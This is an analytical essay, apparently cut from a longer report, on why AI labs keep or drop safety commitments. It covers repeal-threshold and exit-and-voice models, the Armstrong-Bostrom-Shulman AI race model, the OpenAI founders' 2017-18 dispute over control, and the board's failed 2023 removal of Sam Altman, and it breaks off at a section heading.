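The economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to a failing organisation into exit (leaving) and voice (complaining and pushing for change). The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that his thinking began with the question of why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. The shippers with the most reason to complain had switched to trucks, so railway managers no longer heard their complaints. The managers also cared little about the lost revenue, because the state owned and subsidised the railways. In a later reprint of his work, Hirschman (1994) describes voice as "fatally weakened" when an organisation's most valuable members leave.

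The same thing can happen to the blocking minority. Suppose seven of the 30 resign at c = 5, perhaps in protest at the pressure to repeal. The 70 who want repeal then make up 75.3% of the remaining 93 voters, which is enough to repeal the promise. Six resignations would have left them just short, at 74.5%. If the lab replaces those who resign with people who favour repeal, only five resignations are needed, because 75 of the 100 voters then want repeal.

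If repeal needs 75% of all seats, including empty ones, then 70 votes are never enough, however many people resign. Tsebelis describes a similar effect in the European Parliament, where some amendments need a majority of all members. When a third of the members are absent, such an amendment needs the support of three-quarters of those present. A lab that wanted its promise to survive resignations could likewise set its repeal threshold as a share of all seats, including empty ones.

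The possibility of leaving can protect a promise. Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman, notes that voice is weaker when exit is easy but works only if exit is possible. Suppose repealing the promise would drive out some of the lab's best researchers, and losing them would cost each remaining voter 2 units. At c = 5, the 45 people in the middle would gain 1 from repeal but lose 2 from the departures, so they would vote to keep the promise, and it would survive even under simple majority rule. Once the researchers have left, the 45 have nothing more to lose from departures and will vote for repeal.

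Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* analyzes this with game theory. In the model, members lose something by exiting, and leaders can prevent exit by choosing a policy that the unhappy members can accept. Members also give something up to use voice, but it gets them a share of what everyone gains when they stay. A threat to resign should therefore be most effective when the researchers are hard to replace and can afford to leave. The threat is less believable from an employee who would forfeit valuable stock by leaving.

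Leaders who don't want to bargain can instead make it easier for critics to leave. Lowenstein gives the example of Cuba, which tolerated some emigration because it reduced the potential for unrest at home. A lab could similarly offer generous severance or invest in a critic's new company. Each departure might look amicable, but it would make the promise a little easier for the remaining staff to repeal.

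### An enforcer who does not pay

Both labs in the example eventually drop the promise because everyone who votes on it also bears c. Suppose repeal also needs the consent of an outside enforcer who values the promise and bears none of c. At c = 11, all 100 people in the mixed lab would vote to repeal the promise, but it would stand because the enforcer has no reason to consent.

Requiring an enforcer's consent adds little to a commitment unless the enforcer wants something different from the majority. Tsebelis calls a veto player "absorbed" when the others would already block every change that this player would block. For example, a French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority adds no real obstacle. François Mitterrand, a Socialist president facing a right-wing majority, refused to sign its ordinances, but the majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws,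 which he could not veto. A trustee whom the lab's managers choose and can replace is likely to side with them, as a president from the majority's party would side with the majority. If the managers can move the work to a subsidiary that the commitment doesn't cover, they may bypass even an independent trustee, as the majority bypassed Mitterrand.

An enforcer also has to find out about a breach and have the power to act on it. The lab controls most of the evidence, and employees who might report a breach bear part of c through their shares. An enforcer who bears none of c may also insist on the promise after it has stopped doing any good. This is the usual objection to giving outsiders a veto, and it is fair, although it assumes that insiders would judge the matter better.

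Real companies differ from this example in several ways. Most employees have no vote, and a handful of directors decide. The cost of a promise also varies, because someone with millions of dollars in shares loses more from a delay than a new recruit does. And the voters in the example can only keep the promise or repeal it, whereas a board can also weaken it. Suppose that at c = 5 the chief executive proposes a weaker promise that is worth 70% as much to everyone and costs each voter only 1. The 30 would each get 7 − 1 = 6 units, compared with 10 − 5 = 5 under the original promise. The other 70 would also be better off, so the vote to weaken the promise would be unanimous. Tsebelis emphasizes the power to choose which proposal others must accept or reject, and at a company that power usually belongs to management.

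The amendment rule also doesn't guarantee compliance. Managers who lack the votes to repeal a commitment can leave its text unchanged and quietly ignore it, especially if only insiders can see what happens.

### Where the cost comes from

So far c has risen from 2 to 5 with no cause given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry between developers can put cautious developers at a disadvantage.

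In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

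A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

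s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because differences in capability then decide the race and a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

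| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. This complicates promises to publish the results of capability tests, because the results help regulators but also show competitors how close the race is. However, Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

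This simple model assumes that there is a single prize, that every team has the same enmity, and that nobody can make a binding promise. Real companies release one AI system after another and can observe what happens, so the model's percentages are useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

In the formula, competition tempts a team to cut safety, and so break a promise, only if the team cares who wins. When no team knows any team's capabilities, teams with zero enmity choose complete safety however many rivals they have. A researcher who wants cancer cured and doesn't care who cures it has an enmity near zero. Someone who wants to control AI has high enmity, and so does someone with unselfish motives who thinks a rival's control would ruin the world.

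### Telling the three explanations apart

The example makes the motive, competition and belief explanations for a dropped promise more precise. Under the motive explanation, the people in control valued the promise at 1 or 4, when someone else in their position would have valued it at 10. Under the competition explanation, rivals pushed c above 10. Under the belief explanation, people who once valued the promise at 10 now value it at 3 because they came to think it did little good.

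More than one of these can be true. If c rises from 2 to 5 because of a rival and a simple majority then repeals the promise, the rival created the pressure to repeal it. But motives mattered too, because a lab full of people who valued the promise at 10 would have kept it. It helps to ask separately what other people would have done under the same pressure and what the same people would have done under less.

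Comparing companies can help show why a safety promise was dropped. If several companies with very different leaders drop similar promises within a few months of a rival's breakthrough, competition is the likelier cause. If companies under similar pressure behave differently, motives or beliefs probably account for the difference. Within a company, motives would also seem to matter if votes on the promise matched shareholdings, or if the promise was dropped soon after control changed hands while rivals made little progress. Private notes that give a different reason from the public announcement would be even stronger evidence.

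Rivals can also directly test a company that blames competition by offering to accept the same limit under inspection. Refusing the offer is strong evidence against the competition explanation, provided the inspection would work. Accepting it proves less, since a company that is falling behind would also gain from the limit.

If a change of belief explains a change of policy, the evidence should have come before the new policy. The explanation is more believable if the people involved wrote down earlier what would change their minds, and if outside researchers with no shares in the company came to the same view. A company that has only changed its mind about the method should also be willing to pay for another way of reaching the same goal. Honest changes of belief should sometimes be inconvenient. If a company's leaders revise their opinion of the danger five times in a row and each revision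 saves them money, it is reasonable to suspect that the money is affecting their opinions.

Rivals' progress can also honestly change someone's beliefs about whether a pause would help. A pause by the only company able to build a dangerous system delays that system, but a pause by one of four such companies may do little except let a less careful one go first. Someone who supports the first pause and opposes the second has kept the same goal and responded sensibly to competition, so the two explanations overlap. One way to separate them is to ask whether that person would restore the promise if the other three companies stopped, since someone who has decided the system was never dangerous would see no reason to.

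Resignations can also look like a change of belief. If seven worried researchers leave and seven unworried ones replace them, the company's researchers are less worried on average, even though no one has changed their mind. Detecting this requires tracking what each named person believed before and after the promise changed.

The reasons a promise survived also need checking. If a simple majority could have repealed a burdensome promise and chose not to, most of the voters probably still wanted it. If a majority tried to repeal it and failed, it survived because whoever wrote the amendment rule gave a minority the power to block repeal, and that minority used it.

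## Why did OpenAI's founders split in 2017 and 2018?

OpenAI kept its nonprofit structure in 2017 because its founders could not agree on what should replace it. By that summer, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever all doubted that donations could pay for AGI. They spent several weeks arguing about who would control a company that could raise the money. The talks collapsed in September, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

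Musk's later lawsuit made the founders' emails and Brockman's private notes public. Lawyers on both sides chose the passages that became famous, so it helps to read the messages in chronological order.

### The plan of 2015

In May 2015, Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the people working on it get "startup-like compensation if it works". On 24 June he sent a more detailed proposal, which made safety "a first-class requirement". Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology whenever the right use wasn't obvious, and whoever ran the lab probably shouldn't be one of the five.

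Altman also proposed giving researchers a large financial upside that would be "uncorrelated to what they build", because their shares would be in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Someone whose wealth depends on a portfolio of unrelated start-ups loses little money by delaying a dangerous system. Musk replied to Altman, "Agree on all", and the lab followed the plan for a while. In February 2016 its founding staff were getting $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, and new hires could take their bonus in Y Combinator or SpaceX shares.

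The nonprofit form was more Altman's idea than Musk's. In November 2015 Musk objected that combining a nonprofit salary with Y Combinator stock muddied people's incentives, and said an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The two men agreed more firmly that Google was their opponent. Musk, who had already quarrelled with Larry Page, wrote in February 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two months later he wrote that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

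### The cost of computing

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that ideas from top researchers mattered more than large computer clusters. By June 2017, after OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, he was telling Musk that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times. In July he sent a longer plan, which OpenAI (2024) later published. In it he proposed that the lab go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and then increase its hardware spending exponentially each year. He thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

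Musk was giving about $5 million a quarter at the time, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent his lawsuit to trial. At that rate, he would have needed 500 years to give $10 billion.

Sutskever also wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new chip. Less than two years earlier, Brockman had hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning, whichever company came first.

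Nobody seems to have fought to keep OpenAI a nonprofit at this point. In July, Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and relayed messages between him and the others, that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as another possible reason to change course. Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, operate as a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and become a government project at some later date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called the win "the triggering event".

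### Musk's terms

Zilis's notes from late August suggest that Brockman and Sutskever could have accepted Musk having near-full control at first if he put in five to ten hours a week. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. Musk found the list of questions "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

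The talks went on anyway. In early September, Zilis reported that Musk would hardly budge from owning 50–60% of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11% each, according to Local News Matters' trial coverage.

On 13 September Musk described the board he wanted. He could appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would soon grow to 12 or 16 members, and at 16 his four seats would be a quarter of the total.

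The amendment rule undercut the promise that Musk's majority would be temporary, because adding a director required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked new directors and preserved his majority. Musk thought such details hardly mattered because, in his experience, sensible boards almost never fight over a single vote.

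Musk had a reasonable case for wanting control at the start, since he had supplied most of the money and a main investor usually gets a large say. But Altman testified in 2026 that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Altman recalled, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Brockman told the jury that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after they refused him absolute control, and that he had expected Musk to hit him, as TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) reported. Both witnesses were defendants, so their recollections are weaker evidence than the emails, which suggest the same thing.

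### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. The two had nearly accepted Musk's terms. They admitted they had kept quiet about their worries because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. He had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was close to AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual. Hirschman's work on exit and voice supports their argument.

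They asked Altman harder questions. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they praised him for standing up to Musk on control when they had not.

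In a September 2017 email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" People rarely admit such things to those they are bargaining with, so this deserves a lot of weight. They did not want one man to control AGI, but the prospect of money had stopped them from thinking about whether Musk would. Altman's 2015 plan to keep researchers' wealth separate from their work might have prevented this, but all four founders had set it aside once they began to discuss shares in OpenAI itself.

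Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for someone else's start-up. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis then reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it, and that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them and was taking ten days away to think.

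### The refused commitment and the Tesla proposal

According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis explained in early October that by a commitment Musk meant two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and a promise not to recruit colleagues away. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money, and they feared that Musk would start a competitor while they were bound to stay.

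This was partly a refusal to stand by the nonprofit. But Musk had tied a promise about the nonprofit to more power for himself, and the terms would have temporarily taken away their freedom to leave, which he had called their greatest power. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of how they felt about the nonprofit than it first appears. Musk's worry still had some basis, because in November Brockman ranked three ways forward in his notes, and the third was to quit and start something else.

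Musk next proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company, where it would immediately have a billion-dollar budget. The team didn't want to work there. Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out in September that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which OpenAI's mission might not serve.

For a few weeks the founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new digital currency, which they hoped would raise $10 billion. Altman reported that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns about it. By 31 January 2018 Musk had turned against the idea and warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered that evening that their best tool was the moral high ground. To keep it, he wrote, they should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

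Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018. He told staff to find their own way to raise billions of dollars a year and said he would work on AI at Tesla. In December 2018 he said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%", but he kept paying for its offices until September 2020.

### Brockman's notes

In September 2017, Brockman asked in his private notes whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He wrote that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

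News reports disagree about when Brockman wrote this line, and the date affects how bad it looks. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) puts it days after he had told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would suggest bad faith. Local News Matters dates the entry to August. The judge's order gives September, and Fortune (2026) follows it. The order doesn't give the day, but it also quotes Brockman's worry in these notes that accepting "Elon's terms" would ruin "the economics", so he probably wrote them while all four founders were openly bargaining over shares. If so, the line shows that he wanted to be rich, but not that he was deceiving anyone about the nonprofit.

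Later notes, from 6 November, are more awkward for him. Musk's lawyers quoted them, along with notes of a September call, and OpenAI published longer extracts in January 2026. The founders used "B-corp" as shorthand for a public benefit corporation.

| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What the fuller text adds | What difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| In September, Musk wanted an "essentially philanthropic" endeavour | He was asking how to turn the nonprofit into a B-corp or an ordinary company that still fitted this description | It undercuts the claim that he insisted on a nonprofit alone |
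| "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp" | Sutskever had just said that his preference wasn't fixed and he could be happy in a nonprofit | It makes the conclusion look less settled |
| They could not say they were committed, because converting in three months would make it "a lie" | Brockman then drafted a more guarded statement about their concerns and the need to test fundraising | He seems to be trying to avoid a false promise |
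| It would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | He wrote this after a friendly meeting in which Musk encouraged them to try raising money | It reads as a reason not to convert without Musk |
| Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" | Brockman was worrying about a nasty fight over a conversion | The admission is as damaging as before |

OpenAI maintains that nobody lied, because nobody told Musk that they had accepted his terms. That defence is narrow, since Altman and Brockman had both assured him in September that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit, whether or not they signed anything. The judge wrote that a reader could take the notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive, though the law required her at that stage to view the evidence in Musk's favour. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the jury never settled the matter because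 it found that Musk had sued too late.

OpenAI did not address the line about $1 billion in its published reply, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. Brockman had to address it in court in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that he disclosed there that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He had put in no money to get it. He explained that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and he conceded that he had not.

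"Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," Brockman told the court, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In an earlier deposition, he had said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but that it "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Both statements could be true. A person can put the mission first, see several plausible ways to pursue it, and choose one because it would also make him rich. The size of his stake is weak evidence of his motives in 2017, because nobody could have counted on $30 billion then.

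### What each founder wanted

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk presenting himself to the jury as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk wanted both profit and control. The emails support Altman's claim about control, and less strongly his claim about profit. Musk gave about $38 million without taking any shares, and OpenAI says that he turned down equity several times after 2019. He said that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but by OpenAI's account he also said that he didn't care about equity personally.

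Musk's claim to have defended the nonprofit is weak, since he set up a for-profit company for OpenAI in September 2017 and demanded a nonprofit only after the others objected to his terms. He also told the court that he gave his money on condition that OpenAI share its technology openly, but in January 2016 he replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him that the lab should become less open as AGI came closer.

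Sutskever seems to have cared least about the legal form. On the September call he said he had no opinion as long as the main entity was fundamentally philanthropic, and in November he felt it would be morally wrong to throw Musk out.

Altman's motives are the hardest to determine. According to Brockman's notes from 6 November, Altman told him and Sutskever that he mainly wanted them motivated, and that they should work out the B-corp if the nonprofit would make them unhappy. Less than seven weeks earlier, Altman had declared his enthusiasm for the nonprofit. This could be loyalty, flexibility or a preference he was keeping to himself. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman was telling Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans.

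All four wanted to keep Google from building AGI first, and all four said AGI should benefit everyone. They also agreed in principle that nobody should control it. Each could hold that principle sincerely and still think that he, or someone he trusted, was a safe exception for the first few years.

The founders' distrust stopped one person from taking control in 2017, but it produced no lasting rule to stop someone else from doing so later. The ironclad agreement that Brockman and Sutskever had asked for was dropped when the for-profit talks ended, and their questions about Altman led to no written limit on his role. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the founding terms put the nonprofit's board in charge and barred directors with a financial stake from voting where investors' interests conflicted with the mission. These terms addressed the influence of money, but their only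 check on a dominant chief executive was the board itself, and Altman, the new chief executive, had a seat on it.

### Motives, competition or beliefs?

Much of the pressure on the nonprofit came from a change of belief about how much computing power AGI would require. Sutskever wrote down his old view in 2016 and his new one in 2017, with technical reasons, before anyone had settled on a new structure for OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, argued in early 2018 that computing power was necessary for AGI and that OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google. The new belief was also inconvenient, because it meant that a lab with a few dozen staff needed billions of dollars.

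Competition made that belief urgent. The founders could have built AGI slowly on donations if they had been willing to let Google finish first. Under the Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, the mission would even count as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helped others to achieve it. The pressure came partly from Google's progress and partly from how much the founders minded losing to it, which is called enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The founders' enmity towards Google was high, and it had been part of the project since Altman's first email.

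The four men fell out over who would run the company. Neither explanation accounts for the split itself, because they all faced the same rival, had similar estimates of the cost, and had already agreed on a for-profit. Someone with Musk's beliefs but less need for control could have accepted a signed limit on his control, and the company would probably have become a for-profit in 2017 with him in it. Musk's pessimism about OpenAI's chances seems to have been sincere, but it grew stronger after he failed to get control.

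The role of money is harder to judge. Brockman's ranking in November put a B-corp with a suitable control structure first and a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding" second. If the only problem had been paying for computers, a well-funded nonprofit should have done just as well, so something else made the for-profit more attractive. It may have been recruitment, since Brockman told Musk in January that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. It may also have been the $1 billion, which Brockman's own notes make hard to rule out.

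While Musk stayed, he could block a for-profit that he didn't control by withholding money and threatening a public fight, and the other founders could block one that he did. This protected the nonprofit even if neither side was committed to it. His resignation removed one of the two vetoes, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm 13 months later.

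## Why did OpenAI's board fail to make its removal of Sam Altman last?

On 17 November 2023 the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The board clearly had the legal power to remove Altman. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities", responsible for advancing the mission and preserving the principles of the Charter. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired as an expert for the 2026 trial, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. OpenAI's directors also had no duty to put investors first. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this left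 them free to risk driving out hundreds of employees, which a board with such a duty would not ordinarily do.

The board had six members. Three were independent and held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The others were Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

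### The five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever scheduled a call with Altman for the next day, on which the directors told Altman that they were removing him. They briefed Microsoft soon afterwards but told no other investors, and OpenAI's managers learned the news from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors said they removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company; he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE (2023) named three senior researchers who also left: Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI.

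The directors negotiated with Altman over the weekend, but the talks failed. On Sunday night Sutskever told staff that Altman would definitely not return, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch.

Early on Monday 20 November, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's staff then circulated a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

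Late Tuesday night, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two outsiders joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

### The case against Altman

For more than two years the public knew little about why the directors had acted. Musk's lawsuit put most of them under oath.

Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence, but in his October 2025 deposition Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and rejected the word "planning" because removal hadn't been feasible. He was waiting for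 a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and got one after several directors left in quick succession. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the independent directors then asked him for the memo, and he thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo.

Toner testified that no single event had led to the board's decision to remove Altman. She described a pattern that "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). One of her examples was that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). In another example, McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's legal department had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to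 skip an internal safety review before its launch in India (*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*).

Incidents like these matter more to a nonprofit board than they might to other boards. McCauley said the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but the directors depended on management to tell them what the company was doing. If they couldn't trust Altman's account, they couldn't tell whether he was following the mission.

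Altman denied the charge. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings" and an "incredible betrayal" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He was a defendant, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats over the affair, so each side had a reason to defend its conduct. Murati's testimony is harder to discount. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, yet said he told people opposite things, undermined her and was at times deceptive. She also said her complaint was about chaos, not safety. Sutskever linked Altman's conduct more closely to safety, telling the court that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

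In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer exposed a serious weakness in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever hadn't checked her stories with the other people in them. He had written, for example, that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, and he never asked that executive about it. "It didn't occur to me," he said of several such omissions. He couldn't say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. The directors had seen some of Altman's conduct themselves, but much of the seemingly large body of evidence came from Murati.

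### Why the directors explained so little

Nadella testified that the board "never gave me a specific answer" whenever he asked why it had fired Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He called the affair "amateur city". Governance experts told Fortune (2023) at the time that they had too little information to judge whether the board was right.

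Sutskever's caution accounts for some of this silence. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". The secrecy probably made the vote possible, but because of it the directors had not prepared anyone to support them afterwards. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". But McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

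Murati was best placed to explain the decision, since she had supplied much of the evidence and was now running the company. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and later signed the staff letter. Toner said that Murati had been watching for the direction of the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Toner was on the losing side and her remark is bitter, but it fits the evidence about the memo's sources.

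Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience and on poor legal advice. A fuller explanation might have won over Microsoft, because Nadella agreed in court that a lack of candour would be grounds to fire a chief executive. It would probably have been less persuasive to the staff, because many of them trusted Altman and his defenders could have challenged a collection of unchecked screenshots.

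### Who had what to lose

The independent directors had no shares, so they had no direct financial stake in the company's survival. This was intentional, and it led to the sharpest disagreement of the week. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

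Toner's answer was defensible, because a charity formed to make AGI safe and widely beneficial could in principle serve that purpose by closing. But the employees who quoted the remark in their letter took it as proof that the directors were unfit to run the company.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Asked why he opposed merging with another company that professed to care about safety, he said, "I just didn't want to." He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied this and denied having arranged the call. Sutskever confirmed in court that the talks took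 place, so the call is well established, but the directors' views of the merger remain in dispute.

Employees had more money at stake than the independent directors. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation that April. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that the sale was in its final stages when the board acted. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that the sale was back on track after his return, and that it would include up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, from employees and other shareholders. If OpenAI's 770 employees alone had sold $1 billion of stock in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million.

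Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no say in choosing its chief executive. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he was trying to stabilise the company. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he also said he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. His offer to hire them protected Microsoft whatever the directors decided. If the directors gave in, OpenAI would survive as Microsoft's partner, and if they held firm, Microsoft would get many of the people who had built the technology.

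Some researchers seem to have acted mainly out of loyalty. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor left on the first day, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Several employees on work visas signed the letter even though they risked losing the right to stay in the United States. In *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, Carter (2023) took this as a sign of how much loyalty Altman inspired.

Others signed because they cared about safety. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury that she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety. She left OpenAI a year later, when it was closing her team. Her signature in 2023 counted as much towards Altman's return as the signature of someone who admired him or wanted to sell shares.

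### Did money decide it?

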